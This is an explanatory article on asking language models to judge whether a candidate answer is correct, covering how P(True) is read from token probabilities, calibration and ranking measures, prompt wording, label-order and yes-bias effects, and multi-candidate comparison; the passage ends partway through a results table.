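# Asking language models whether an answer is correct: yes/no verification prompts, reasoning and model beliefs

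## What is being measured when a model judges an answer?

A verification prompt gives a language model a question and a candidate answer and asks whether the answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method with the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" and the candidate answer "George Washington". The prompt shows both, offers the options (A) True and (B) False, and ends with "The proposed answer is:", which the model completes with its verdict.

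People collect a model's verdicts for practical reasons, such as grading another model's output or discarding doubtful answers. Researchers also treat verdicts as evidence of what the model believes, which is much harder to defend, partly because a verdict is predicted text like the rest of the model's output.

### From next-token prediction to a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, gives the example of the probability that "fish" follows "Thanks for all the". The network computes a number for each token, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model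 again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times that of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on.

A language model can answer a question by continuing the text, as *Transformers and Large Language Models* illustrates with "Who wrote The Origin of Species". A verification prompt works the same way, except that its wording confines the reply to one token, the verdict. Suppose that after "The proposed answer is:" the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "A" (True), 0.06 to "B" (False) and 0.04 to everything else. An observer can record the verdict, "True", or use the probabilities to compute P(True), the affirmative share of the two verdicts, which is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.06), or about 0.94.

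The generated word carries less information than the probability behind it. If the program always picks the likeliest token, a model that gives "True" a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.99 both return "True". If the program samples instead, a model at 0.94 returns "False" about one time in seventeen. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) therefore uses the logits for True and False and ignores the generated text. Only four of the commercial models tested in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on self-knowledge, returned token probabilities. For the others, an observer has to rely on the generated words or repeat the prompt many times and count the answers.

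A model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving its verdict. The chain consists of ordinary tokens generated one at a time, and each becomes part of the text that conditions the next. For the Washington question, the model might write that the Constitution created the office and that Washington took it up in 1789, before ending with "True". The probability of the verdict token then depends on the question, the candidate answer and that particular chain, so another sampled chain may give a different probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this dependence explicit in its notation for a model that answers and then states its confidence. The model writes a reasoning trace r, then an answer a, then a confidence c, which depends on the question, r and a. "The model's P(True)" is therefore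 underspecified until we know what text, if any, came between the prompt and the verdict.

### Correctness, ability and self-prediction

Three questions get mixed up in discussions of whether models "know what they know".

"Is this answer correct?" is a question about the world, even when the model wrote the answer. Whether Washington was the first president does not depend on who proposed him. Kadavath and colleagues note that they use "correct" to mean correct by accepted human standards, and that their analysis cannot separate the truth from what people say. In practice, researchers judge correctness by comparing the answer with an answer key.

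"Can I answer this question?" is about the model, because different models can answer different questions. Kadavath and colleagues use P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", to mean the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly, estimated without showing it a candidate answer. They also note that a model that predicts its own success may only have learned how hard questions are in general.

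The question "Which answer would I give?" is about the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. One of the prompts in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is a minimal version of this question. It asks the model to predict the first, second or third word of the reply it would normally write.

The answers can come apart. A model may fail to find the prime factors of 8,051 and still confirm by multiplication that 83 × 97 is right, so it can judge an answer it could not have produced. Or take a question that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans: name a composite integer between 1 and 100. Nearly any model can answer it and can judge that 91 is a correct reply, yet it may have no idea which of the 74 possible numbers it would name. (Evans's own point was that random guessing succeeds about three times in four here, which makes success a shaky sign of knowledge.)

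Experiments on the two questions about the model itself have produced modest results. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests each with a game. In the Delegate Game, a model may answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and does well by passing on the questions it would get wrong. Most of the models did this better than chance, but the correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in an earlier test never exceeded 0.32, where 1 would be perfect, and surface cues such as question length may account for part of that. In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and must choose a different one, without seeing what it had chosen. Several models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral message that the answer had been lost. For some of them, though, added randomness explains the changes about as well as self-prediction.

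Other work on self-prediction is just as divided. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour and found that it did so better than a second model trained on the same behavioural record. This looks like privileged access, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also covers a deflationary account, in which models are good at predicting whatever resembles them and a model resembles itself most.

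A verification prompt asks only whether an answer is correct, so it can be useful whether or not models can introspect. A model with no access to its own states could still give excellent verdicts, which means that excellent verdicts are not evidence of introspection. If the model is judging only correctness, its judgment should not depend on who wrote the answer. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer coming from the user.

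### A provisional definition of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. Philosophers disagree about what that consists in. Representationalists hold that a believer has an inner representation that has the right content and plays the right role in thinking. Dispositionalists hold that belief is a matter of what the believer does and would do, and that the internal structure is incidental.

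The dispositional view is more convenient for prompts, because they reveal only outputs. Provisionally, a model believes an answer if it has a stable disposition to treat that answer as correct. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, describes what this disposition would involve for a language model, writing "belief*" with an asterisk to set aside the question of consciousness. The model would consistently affirm the proposition when asked, rarely deny it or profess ignorance, rely on it when other outputs depend on it, and draw its obvious consequences. It would keep doing so until contrary evidence appeared.

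By that standard, answering "True" to "George Washington" is only one of many signs of the belief. A model that holds it should also name Washington when nobody proposes him, reject Thomas Jefferson, and keep to both answers when the wording changes. The encyclopedia lists a standard objection to dispositional accounts: what someone assents to can differ from what they believe, as with a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. In models, the two can also differ because of a yes-bias, a tendency to affirm whatever the model is shown. A model with this bias will say "True" to both Washington and Jefferson, so its answer to Washington is not evidence of what it believes about presidents.

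A high P(True) also does not establish that a verdict is stable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The two verdicts look the same in isolation, but the one about Oslo is more fragile. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the response to any single prompt as a noisy measurement of a belief rather than as the belief itself. Showing that verdicts satisfy the definition therefore requires tests that go well beyond one yes-or-no answer.

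### Calibration and ranking

A model can hold a stable false belief, so comparing its verdicts with an answer key measures only how well they track the truth, not whether they reflect what the model believes. Tracking the truth is easier to measure than belief and requires two values for each candidate answer: a score, such as P(True), and an outcome, which is 1 if the candidate was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

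Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers, not of any one answer. A model that scores every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on a set where 70% are correct and poorly calibrated on a set where 40% are, even though its scores are the same on both.

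Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the idea into a number. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between mean score and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean score in bin|

The Brier score is the mean of (score − outcome)² and doesn't require bins. Lower is better, and a constant score of 0.5 always gives 0.25.

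AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Four candidate answers, two correct and two wrong, are enough to see the difference.

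| Candidate | Outcome | Score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.0100 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0400 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |

Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The correct answer scored 0.90 ranks above both wrong answers, while the correct answer scored 0.80 ranks above the wrong answer at 0.30 but below the one at 0.85. The correct answer ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The squared errors add up to 0.8625, which gives a Brier score of about 0.216, and most of it comes from the wrong answer at 0.85. Mean confidence is 0.71 and accuracy is 0.50, so the scores are overconfident by about 21 percentage points.

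On a set this small, ECE depends heavily on how the scores are binned. It is about 0.21 with one bin, or with two bins divided at 0.5, but 0.36 with a separate bin for each answer, even though the scores are the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity to binning among the measure's weaknesses, along with a worse one, which is that a constant score equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. Here, giving all four candidates a score of 0.5 would have that effect. The AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the Brier score would rise to 0.25, because the scores would no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

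A model's scores can also rank answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives two correct answers scores of 0.99 and 0.98, and two wrong answers 0.97 and 0.96. Its AUROC is 1, but it is about 97% sure of answers that are right half the time, and its Brier score of 0.47 is far worse than if it had given every answer 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any adjustment that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

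The usual adjustment of this kind is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax. For a two-way verdict with a logit gap d in favour of "True", P(True) is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). Raising T from 1 to 2.5 lowers P(True) from 0.98 to 0.83 for a gap of 4, and from 0.88 to 0.69 for a gap of 2. Both scores move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same.

Measured cases look much like the invented ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 had a mean confidence of 0.973 over 554 placements in a collaborative task and got 53% of them right. A temperature of 16.5 cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, while the AUROC changed little, from 0.644 to 0.623. The AUROC can change because, with more than two options, temperature can reorder scores across questions. Mean confidence after the correction was 0.531, almost identical to accuracy,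 but an ECE of 0.157 remained because overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others can cancel out in the average.

Newer models still have this problem. On a set of medical questions in *Jev in Medicine* (2026), the probabilities GPT-6 Sol gave to its chosen options ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.801), but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.146. Only 41.1% of the answers with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct, though few answers fell in this range, since 93.2% scored 0.9 or higher.

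Calibration can also improve without any gain in ranking. A verification step in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) lowered ECE by pulling all confidence scores towards the model's accuracy, but AUROC fell on three of four datasets.

Which measure matters depends on how the scores will be used. Picking the best of several candidates, or sending the most doubtful tenth to a human, requires only a good ranking. AUROC is also a fairer test for scores on an arbitrary scale, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it. But someone who acts whenever P(True) exceeds 0.9, because one error in ten is tolerable, needs answers scored 0.9 to be correct about 90% of the time. Developers rarely publish evidence of such calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in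 the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

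## How is the prompt written and its reply turned into a probability?

A verification prompt has up to six parts: the question, the candidate answer, the request for a judgment, the labels for the two verdicts, any worked examples, and a rule for doubtful cases. Many prompts leave out the last two. Changing any of these parts can change the verdict, even when the model and the facts stay the same.

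The basic design has hardly changed since Kadavath and colleagues published it in 2022. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which traces models' answers back to their training data, uses nearly the same prompt with the options renamed. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares ways to train one model for several kinds of task, uses a stricter prompt that also includes instructions for when the model is unsure.

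| Part | Kadavath and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | *To Mix or To Merge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answer | Labelled "Proposed Answer" | The same, below the multiple-choice options | The final answer only, marked as quoted data |
| Request | Say whether the answer is true or false | Judge whether the answer is correct | Judge strictly, without solving the problem |
| Verdict labels | (A) True, (B) False | A: CORRECT, B: INCORRECT | CORRECT, INCORRECT |
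| Worked examples | Six fixed ones, or 20 from the same task | None | None |
| Rule for doubtful cases | None | None | Choose INCORRECT |

### The experiments of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues studied models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nearly all their experiments used pure language models, which were trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

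The first experiments used ordinary multiple-choice questions, which the model answered with a letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, but less so when they had to write out the chosen option in full. A letter is a single token, whereas the probability of a written answer is split among different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The choice of verdict labels matters for the same reason.

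A model can do well on multiple choice just by comparing the options, even if it can't tell whether any of them is right. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, fell sharply. The probabilities for the new option were badly calibrated, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. Adding five or twenty worked examples did not solve the problem.

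The true/false format avoids "none of the above" by showing one candidate answer at a time. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers took the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the model to judge each one separately. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The test was favourable, though, because people had written the candidate answers and exactly half of them were correct. A model that gave every answer a probability of 0.5 would have been perfectly calibrated. The largest model's result is more impressive than that because its scores were spread across the range.

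Results were worse when the models judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, missing-word puzzles, school mathematics problems and short Python programming tasks. P(True) was typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, although the largest model's scores still noticeably separated correct answers from wrong ones. Nearly every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5.

Kadavath and colleagues call this condition "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt contained no examples from the task being tested. The term usually means that a prompt has no worked examples at all, but this one had six fixed examples, three with the verdict "True" and three with "False". One of the false examples gave the product of 33 and 849 as 28,347 instead of 28,017. The researchers used the first prompt they tried and did not optimise it.

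Replacing the six fixed examples with twenty from the same task improved calibration considerably but improved AUROC much less. (Both prompts also listed other answers the model had sampled.) A plausible explanation is that the model can tell from the twenty examples how often answers to this kind of question are correct, which would shift all the scores up or down without changing their order much. However, on the programming and school mathematics problems, which call for long answers, the fixed examples seemed to work better for selecting correct answers. Some of the good calibration was trivial, because the smaller models failed almost every arithmetic, mathematics and programming problem and so could be calibrated by always giving a P(True) near zero.

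One brief experiment tested a model further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. Its probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three different evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to RLHF, which tends to concentrate probability on the best-rewarded behaviour. They warn that more intensive training could cause miscalibration that no temperature would correct. A temperature of 2.5 does not suit every model; GPT-4.1 needed 16.5.

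Later work has confirmed that a verdict's probability can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions, asking each to verify the option it had scored highest. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 but an expected calibration error of 0.239. Only Phi-2 was reasonably calibrated, with errors of 0.064 on ARC-Challenge and 0.073 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The other four models had errors from 0.239 to 0.591. All four had received chat, instruction or reasoning training, which fits the 2022 finding about RLHF, but a single well-calibrated model is weak evidence.

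The same results qualify the 2022 finding that self-evaluation improves with model size. It did improve between the two Qwen models, from an AUROC of 0.765 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.886 at 7 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.463 on the same questions, slightly worse than guessing. TinyLlama scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which means it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

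### From logits to P(True)

P(True) can be hard to read off because a model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of each answer word. "True", "TRUE" and " True" with a leading space can all be separate tokens, and the model may divide its probability among them. Counting only one version can miss most of the affirmative probability.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* solves this by pooling the variants. Let T be the set of affirmative tokens, F the set of negative tokens and ℓ(v) the logit of token v. The pooled logits are

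L(True) = log of the sum of exp(ℓ(v)) over all v in T

L(False) = log of the sum of exp(ℓ(v)) over all v in F

and the score is

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L(True) − L(False))))

This is still the affirmative share of the two verdicts, because the softmax divides every token's exponential by the same sum, which cancels out.

Suppose " True" has a logit of 2.0, "True" has 1.0, and the only negative token, " False", has 1.5. The exponentials of the two affirmative logits are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, and the exponential of the negative logit is 4.48. P(True) is therefore 10.11 / (10.11 + 4.48), or about 0.69. The pooled logits give the same result. L(True) is about 2.31, which is 0.81 more than the negative logit, and the formula converts that difference to 0.69.

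Without pooling, the result would depend on which affirmative token the observer read. Comparing only " True" with " False" gives a P(True) of 0.62, while comparing only "True" with " False" gives 0.38, which reverses the verdict. The two pools must also cover the same variants. If the vocabulary also contained "False" without the space, with a logit of 0.5, leaving it out would give a P(True) of 0.69 instead of the correct 0.62.

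Formatting affects where the verdict token appears and which form it takes. If the reply begins with a parenthesis, as in "(A)", the tokenizer may treat the parenthesis as a separate token, and the letter's probability then has to be read one position later. A space at the end of the prompt can change which variant of the verdict token comes next. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* ends its prompt with a space after "Answer:" to keep the next token predictable, and uses "1" and "0" instead if a tokenizer has no usable single-token version of the two verdict words.

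The formula ignores the probability of tokens other than the verdicts. A model that puts 69% on "True" and 31% on "False" gets a P(True) of 0.69. So does a model that puts 0.69% on "True", 0.31% on "False" and the remaining 99% on starting a sentence such as "It depends". In the second case, the score is based on replies the model would almost never give. Recording the total probability of the verdict tokens alongside P(True) shows when this happens, and the prompt is worth rewriting if the total is small.

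If a service doesn't return token probabilities, a user can send the same prompt many times and count the yes and no replies. If k of the n readable replies are yes, the estimated probability of yes is k/n. Its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability. At p = 0.9, the standard error is about 0.07 with 20 samples and 0.03 with 100.

Counting works least well near 0 and 1, where many models' scores lie. Twenty samples will all be affirmative 82% of the time if P(True) is 0.99 and 36% of the time if it is 0.95, so answers with these two probabilities often get the same score. Such ties make it harder to rank the answers a model is most confident about.

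Counting sampled verdicts estimates the model's own probability only at a temperature of 1 and with no tokens excluded. At a temperature of 0.6, a P(True) of 0.80 split between one affirmative and one negative token becomes 0.91. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total and drops the rest. With a top-p of 0.95, an affirmative token with a probability of 0.96 is the only one kept, so every reply is affirmative. *To Mix or To Merge* samples its verdicts with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Those settings are reasonable for collecting verdicts but would distort any probability estimated by counting them.

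### How wording changes the proposition

Some wording changes give the model a different proposition to judge, while others are cosmetic. The effects of cosmetic changes depend on the model and the questions, as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found when it altered a prompt's opening sentence.

*To Mix or To Merge* includes a rule for doubtful cases in its prompt: "If you cannot determine correctness, choose INCORRECT." A sensible verifier would otherwise affirm any answer more likely to be right than wrong. The rule brings "correct" closer to meaning "I can establish that this is right", so "incorrect" covers both answers the model has found to be wrong and answers it could not assess.

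Suppose a model judges 100 candidate answers. It can establish that 60 are right and 20 are wrong, but it cannot settle the other 20, of which 12 are right. If it rejects the doubtful ones, it affirms 60 answers and wrongly rejects 12, for an accuracy of 88%. If it accepts them, it affirms 80 answers and wrongly accepts 8, for an accuracy of 92%. The model has the same information in both cases, but its affirmation rate differs by 20 percentage points. Rejecting doubtful answers makes sense if a wrong acceptance is harmful, but it makes the verdict a poor measure of belief, because a "no" may mean only that the model could not determine whether the answer was right.

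The program that reads the replies can apply a similar rule itself. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a reply with no readable verdict counts as "incorrect". A model that doesn't follow the format or reaches its length limit before giving a verdict will look stricter than it is. Counting unreadable replies separately avoids this. A third option such as "cannot determine" would separate uncertainty from rejection, but P(True) as usually computed leaves out that option's probability, so it has to be reported too.

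The same prompt also tells the model not to solve the problem. This makes little difference for some questions, such as checking proposed factors of 8,051. But the answer to a contest mathematics problem may be a bare number, which is hard to judge without working the problem out. The model then has to give something like an estimate of plausibility, and the rule for doubtful cases pushes that estimate towards "incorrect". It is hard to know whether the models complied, because *To Mix or To Merge* left their thinking mode on, with room for 32,768 tokens, and a model could have solved the problem before giving its verdict. The paper used only one wording for this kind of verification, so it does not show how much either instruction changed the results.

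A second prompt in the paper tests a third proposition by showing the model a piece of reasoning without its final answer and asking whether the reasoning is sufficient to support a correct answer. Reasoning can be insufficient even when the answer it led to is right, so a reply of "insufficient" doesn't mean that the model judged the answer wrong.

The best recent evidence on wording comes from prompts that mention what the user believes. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The models could answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true, because the user has just said they believe it. The researchers used 500 true and 500 false statements for X, and 18 ways of expressing the user's attitude to it.

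The models often judged X instead. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was about 14 points lower for true statements. This reversal makes sense if the models were checking facts. When someone doubts a true statement, a model that answers "no" is rejecting the doubt as mistaken instead of answering the question.

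The user's stated confidence made a difference only at the top of the range. For the five largest models, accuracy was at least 73% when the user claimed to be anywhere from 0% to 80% confident. At 100%, accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true statements changed by less than 5.

Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the percentage of correct replies for false statements, averaged over the ten models.

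| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

One added instruction raised accuracy on the first group of expressions from 48.3% to 80.7%, so most of the errors there came from the models answering a different question, not from an inability to report what the user had said. Their written reasoning supports this. On false statements, chains that mainly checked the facts led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

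An intervention inside the models gave weaker support. Nguyen and Salim reduced how strongly the answer tokens drew on the statement through attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the belief question rose from 59% to 71% for false statements, while accuracy at judging whether those statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects.

A verification prompt such as "I think it was George Washington. Am I right?" contains a claim about history and a claim about the user, and the experiment shows that models can confuse the two. The experiment did not test whether mentioning a belief also makes verdicts about facts less accurate, but a prompt can easily avoid this possible problem by presenting the candidate answer without attributing it to anyone and asking whether it is correct.

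### Label order and negated questions

In the 2022 format, "True" is always option (A) and comes first. A model that favours the first option, or the letter A, will therefore give every candidate a higher P(True), which looks just like a yes-bias. Asking twice, with "True" and "False" swapped the second time, corrects for this.

Suppose the logit gap in favour of "True" is 2.0 when "True" is option (A) and 0.4 when it is option (B). The two values of P(True) are 0.88 and 0.60. If the preference for (A) raises the gap by a fixed amount in the first layout and lowers it by the same amount in the second, that amount is 0.8 and the gap without it is 1.2, which gives a P(True) of 0.77. Averaging the two probabilities directly gives 0.74. Both results are well below 0.88 because listing "True" as option (A) had raised the original value.

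The right answer in Nguyen and Salim's test was always "yes", which was normally option (A), so they checked whether the order of the options mattered. No model's accuracy fell sharply when they moved "yes" to other positions, so option order does not explain their main result. It could still shift a probability by several points, which matters for calibration even if it seldom changes the model's answer.

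Swapping labels does nothing about a preference for the word "yes" itself. For that, the second prompt has to reverse the question and ask whether the proposed answer is wrong. If a model treats the two questions consistently, its probabilities of saying "yes" to them add up to 1. The average over both forms is

½ × [P(yes, it is correct) + 1 − P(yes, it is wrong)]

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether an answer is correct and 0.6 when asked whether it is wrong. Averaging 0.8 and 1 − 0.6 gives a probability of 0.6 that the answer is correct. The two "yes" probabilities add up to 1.4, and the excess of 0.4 over 1 measures how much the model says "yes" regardless of the question. The average alone does not distinguish a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on both questions from an undecided model that gives it 0.5 on both, because the average is 0.5 for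 both models.

The excess may also arise because the model overlooked the reversal and answered the same question twice. Plainly wrong candidates help distinguish the two causes. If the candidate for first president is Thomas Jefferson, a model with a strong yes-bias will say "yes" both when asked whether he is correct and when asked whether he is wrong, while a model that overlooks the reversal will say "no" to both.

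Direct evidence on negated verification questions is scarce. Nguyen and Salim found that phrases such as "don't believe" shrank or reversed the gap between true and false statements, but the statement and question in their prompts were always both affirmative or both negated. They leave mixed cases, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", for future work. The "none of the above" experiment is also relevant, since choosing that option means rejecting every other answer, and the models of 2022 chose it too rarely. Averaging over the plain and negated questions is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that the model understands both equally well.

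### Do models favour their own answers?

A model might be lenient towards its own answers for two reasons. The content of an answer might lead the model to accept it, since whatever led the model to write a wrong answer can also lead it to accept that answer. Or the model might rate an answer more highly because the prompt presents it as the model's own.

Kadavath and colleagues report that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, which makes self-evaluation harder than judging answers written by people. The effect can't come from recognising authorship in any simple sense, because the prompt doesn't say who wrote the answer and the model has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from anyone else's. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and reject.

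They also had models of each size judge answers written by models of the other sizes. Every judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, probably because weaker models make more obvious mistakes. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers, which suggests that judging its own work does not cancel out a model's advantage from being more capable. These results are little evidence about whether models are lenient toward their own answers, because the comparison used AUROC, which would not change if a judge raised its scores for all its own answers by the same amount.

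Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is labelled as their own. This is evidence of the second kind, because only the attribution changes.

*LUMOS* shows that not all models are lenient. The smallest model, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered 75.5% of questions drawn from academic texts in its training data, but only 28.0% of its verdicts on its own answers were right. Accepting every answer would have scored 75.5%. To score 28.0%, the model must have rejected at least 63% of its correct answers. This fits a model that says "incorrect" too often, although Ye and colleagues describe it as indiscriminately overconfident. Because "incorrect" was always option B, a preference for that letter could have produced the same numbers.

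The 32-billion-parameter model did much better on the same questions, with 83.8% of its verdicts right, which Ye and colleagues interpret as genuine self-assessment. But 83.0% of its answers were correct, so always giving the verdict "correct" would have been right almost as often. On two sets of questions about events after the model's training, its verdicts were right 54.8% and 53.5% of the time, while always giving the verdict "incorrect" would have been right about 56% of the time on both. These sets excluded any question that one of the models had answered correctly in a preliminary test. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of correct and incorrect answers or report how often each verdict occurred.

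Accuracy can't show whether a model judges its own answers differently, because a lenient verifier looks good when most answers are right and a harsh one looks good when most are wrong. A better test would give a model wrong answers of equal difficulty, some its own and some from other models, and present each one both as the model's own and as someone else's. Comparing how often the model accepted them in each of the four conditions would separate the effect of having written an answer from the effect of being told it had.

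## What changes when the model weighs several candidate answers?

A basic verification prompt shows one candidate answer, but how plausible that answer looks may depend on the alternatives. To include them, an observer can list several candidates and then ask whether a particular one is correct, ask which of two candidates is correct, or ask about each candidate in a separate prompt and compare the scores.

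Judging answers separately and choosing between them can give different results. A model that has learned little about the third president of the United States might output "True" for both Thomas Jefferson and James Monroe in separate prompts. If it has to choose between them, its choice won't show that it would have accepted each one separately. If the choice is between James Monroe and John Adams, the model can't give a right answer unless the prompt lets it reject both.

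### Listing other candidates before the verdict

Kadavath and colleagues sampled five of the model's own answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and listed them all under the words "Here are some brainstormed ideas". They then presented one of the five as the "Possible Answer", with the usual True and False options. In their example, the model has to judge whether Monroe was the third US president after seeing a list that contains Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each.

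The list improved self-evaluation significantly on all the tasks with short answers, but it helped less with programming and school mathematics.

Seeing Jefferson's name may help the model recognize that Monroe is wrong. The list also shows how often the model gave each answer, and the model could be using that count. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives each of four different wrong answers 10% of the time. When the candidate is correct, the list contains 3.4 copies of it on average (the candidate itself plus 60% of the other four answers in the list). When the candidate is wrong, the average is only 1.4. In this example, the count alone separates right answers from wrong ones quite well, without any knowledge of presidents.

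The fixed prompt might have taught the model to count how often the candidate appears in the list of ideas. Each of the prompt's six worked examples lists five ideas, and the candidate appears three times if the verdict is "True" and once if it is "False". A model could get all six right by checking whether the candidate makes up most of the list.

Vote counting would also explain the smaller gains on long answers. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so the list has few exact copies to count. This is weak evidence for vote counting, though, because comparing five whole programs is also harder than comparing five names.

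A simple test would be to remove the duplicates from the list. If the list still helps, the gain comes from the content of the alternatives. Shuffling the list would only test whether the order matters, because it leaves the counts unchanged. A better test would keep the same distinct answers but vary the number of copies, so that the candidate appears once in one version and three times in another. If the verdict changes between versions, it depends on the number of copies. Kadavath and colleagues describe none of these controls, though they note that the method resembles self-consistency, in which an observer counts how many sampled answers agree. They compare prompts with and without the list, which doesn't show whether the gain comes from the content of the alternatives or from how often each answer appears.

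Counting votes is a reasonable way to judge an answer, because frequent answers are often right. But if P(True) mostly follows how often an answer appears among the samples, it repeats information that an observer could get by counting them, and it shouldn't be treated as independent evidence of what the model believes.

### Comparing two answers to find the error

A model may miss an error when it reads one solution alone but find it when it compares that solution with another that differs at that step. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used this idea to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions and judged the promising ones up to 50 times each in separate prompts. Each solution's score was its share of favourable verdicts. If the three best solutions scored within 5 percentage points of one another but had different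 final answers, the model compared them in pairs. It looked for the points where the two solutions diverged and decided which was right at each one. It repeated each comparison 100 times, and the solution that won the most match-ups became the final answer.

The table shows how many problems this procedure solved with and without the comparisons, and how many were solved by taking the most common of the 200 answers.

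| Problem set | Most common answer | Separate verdicts only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

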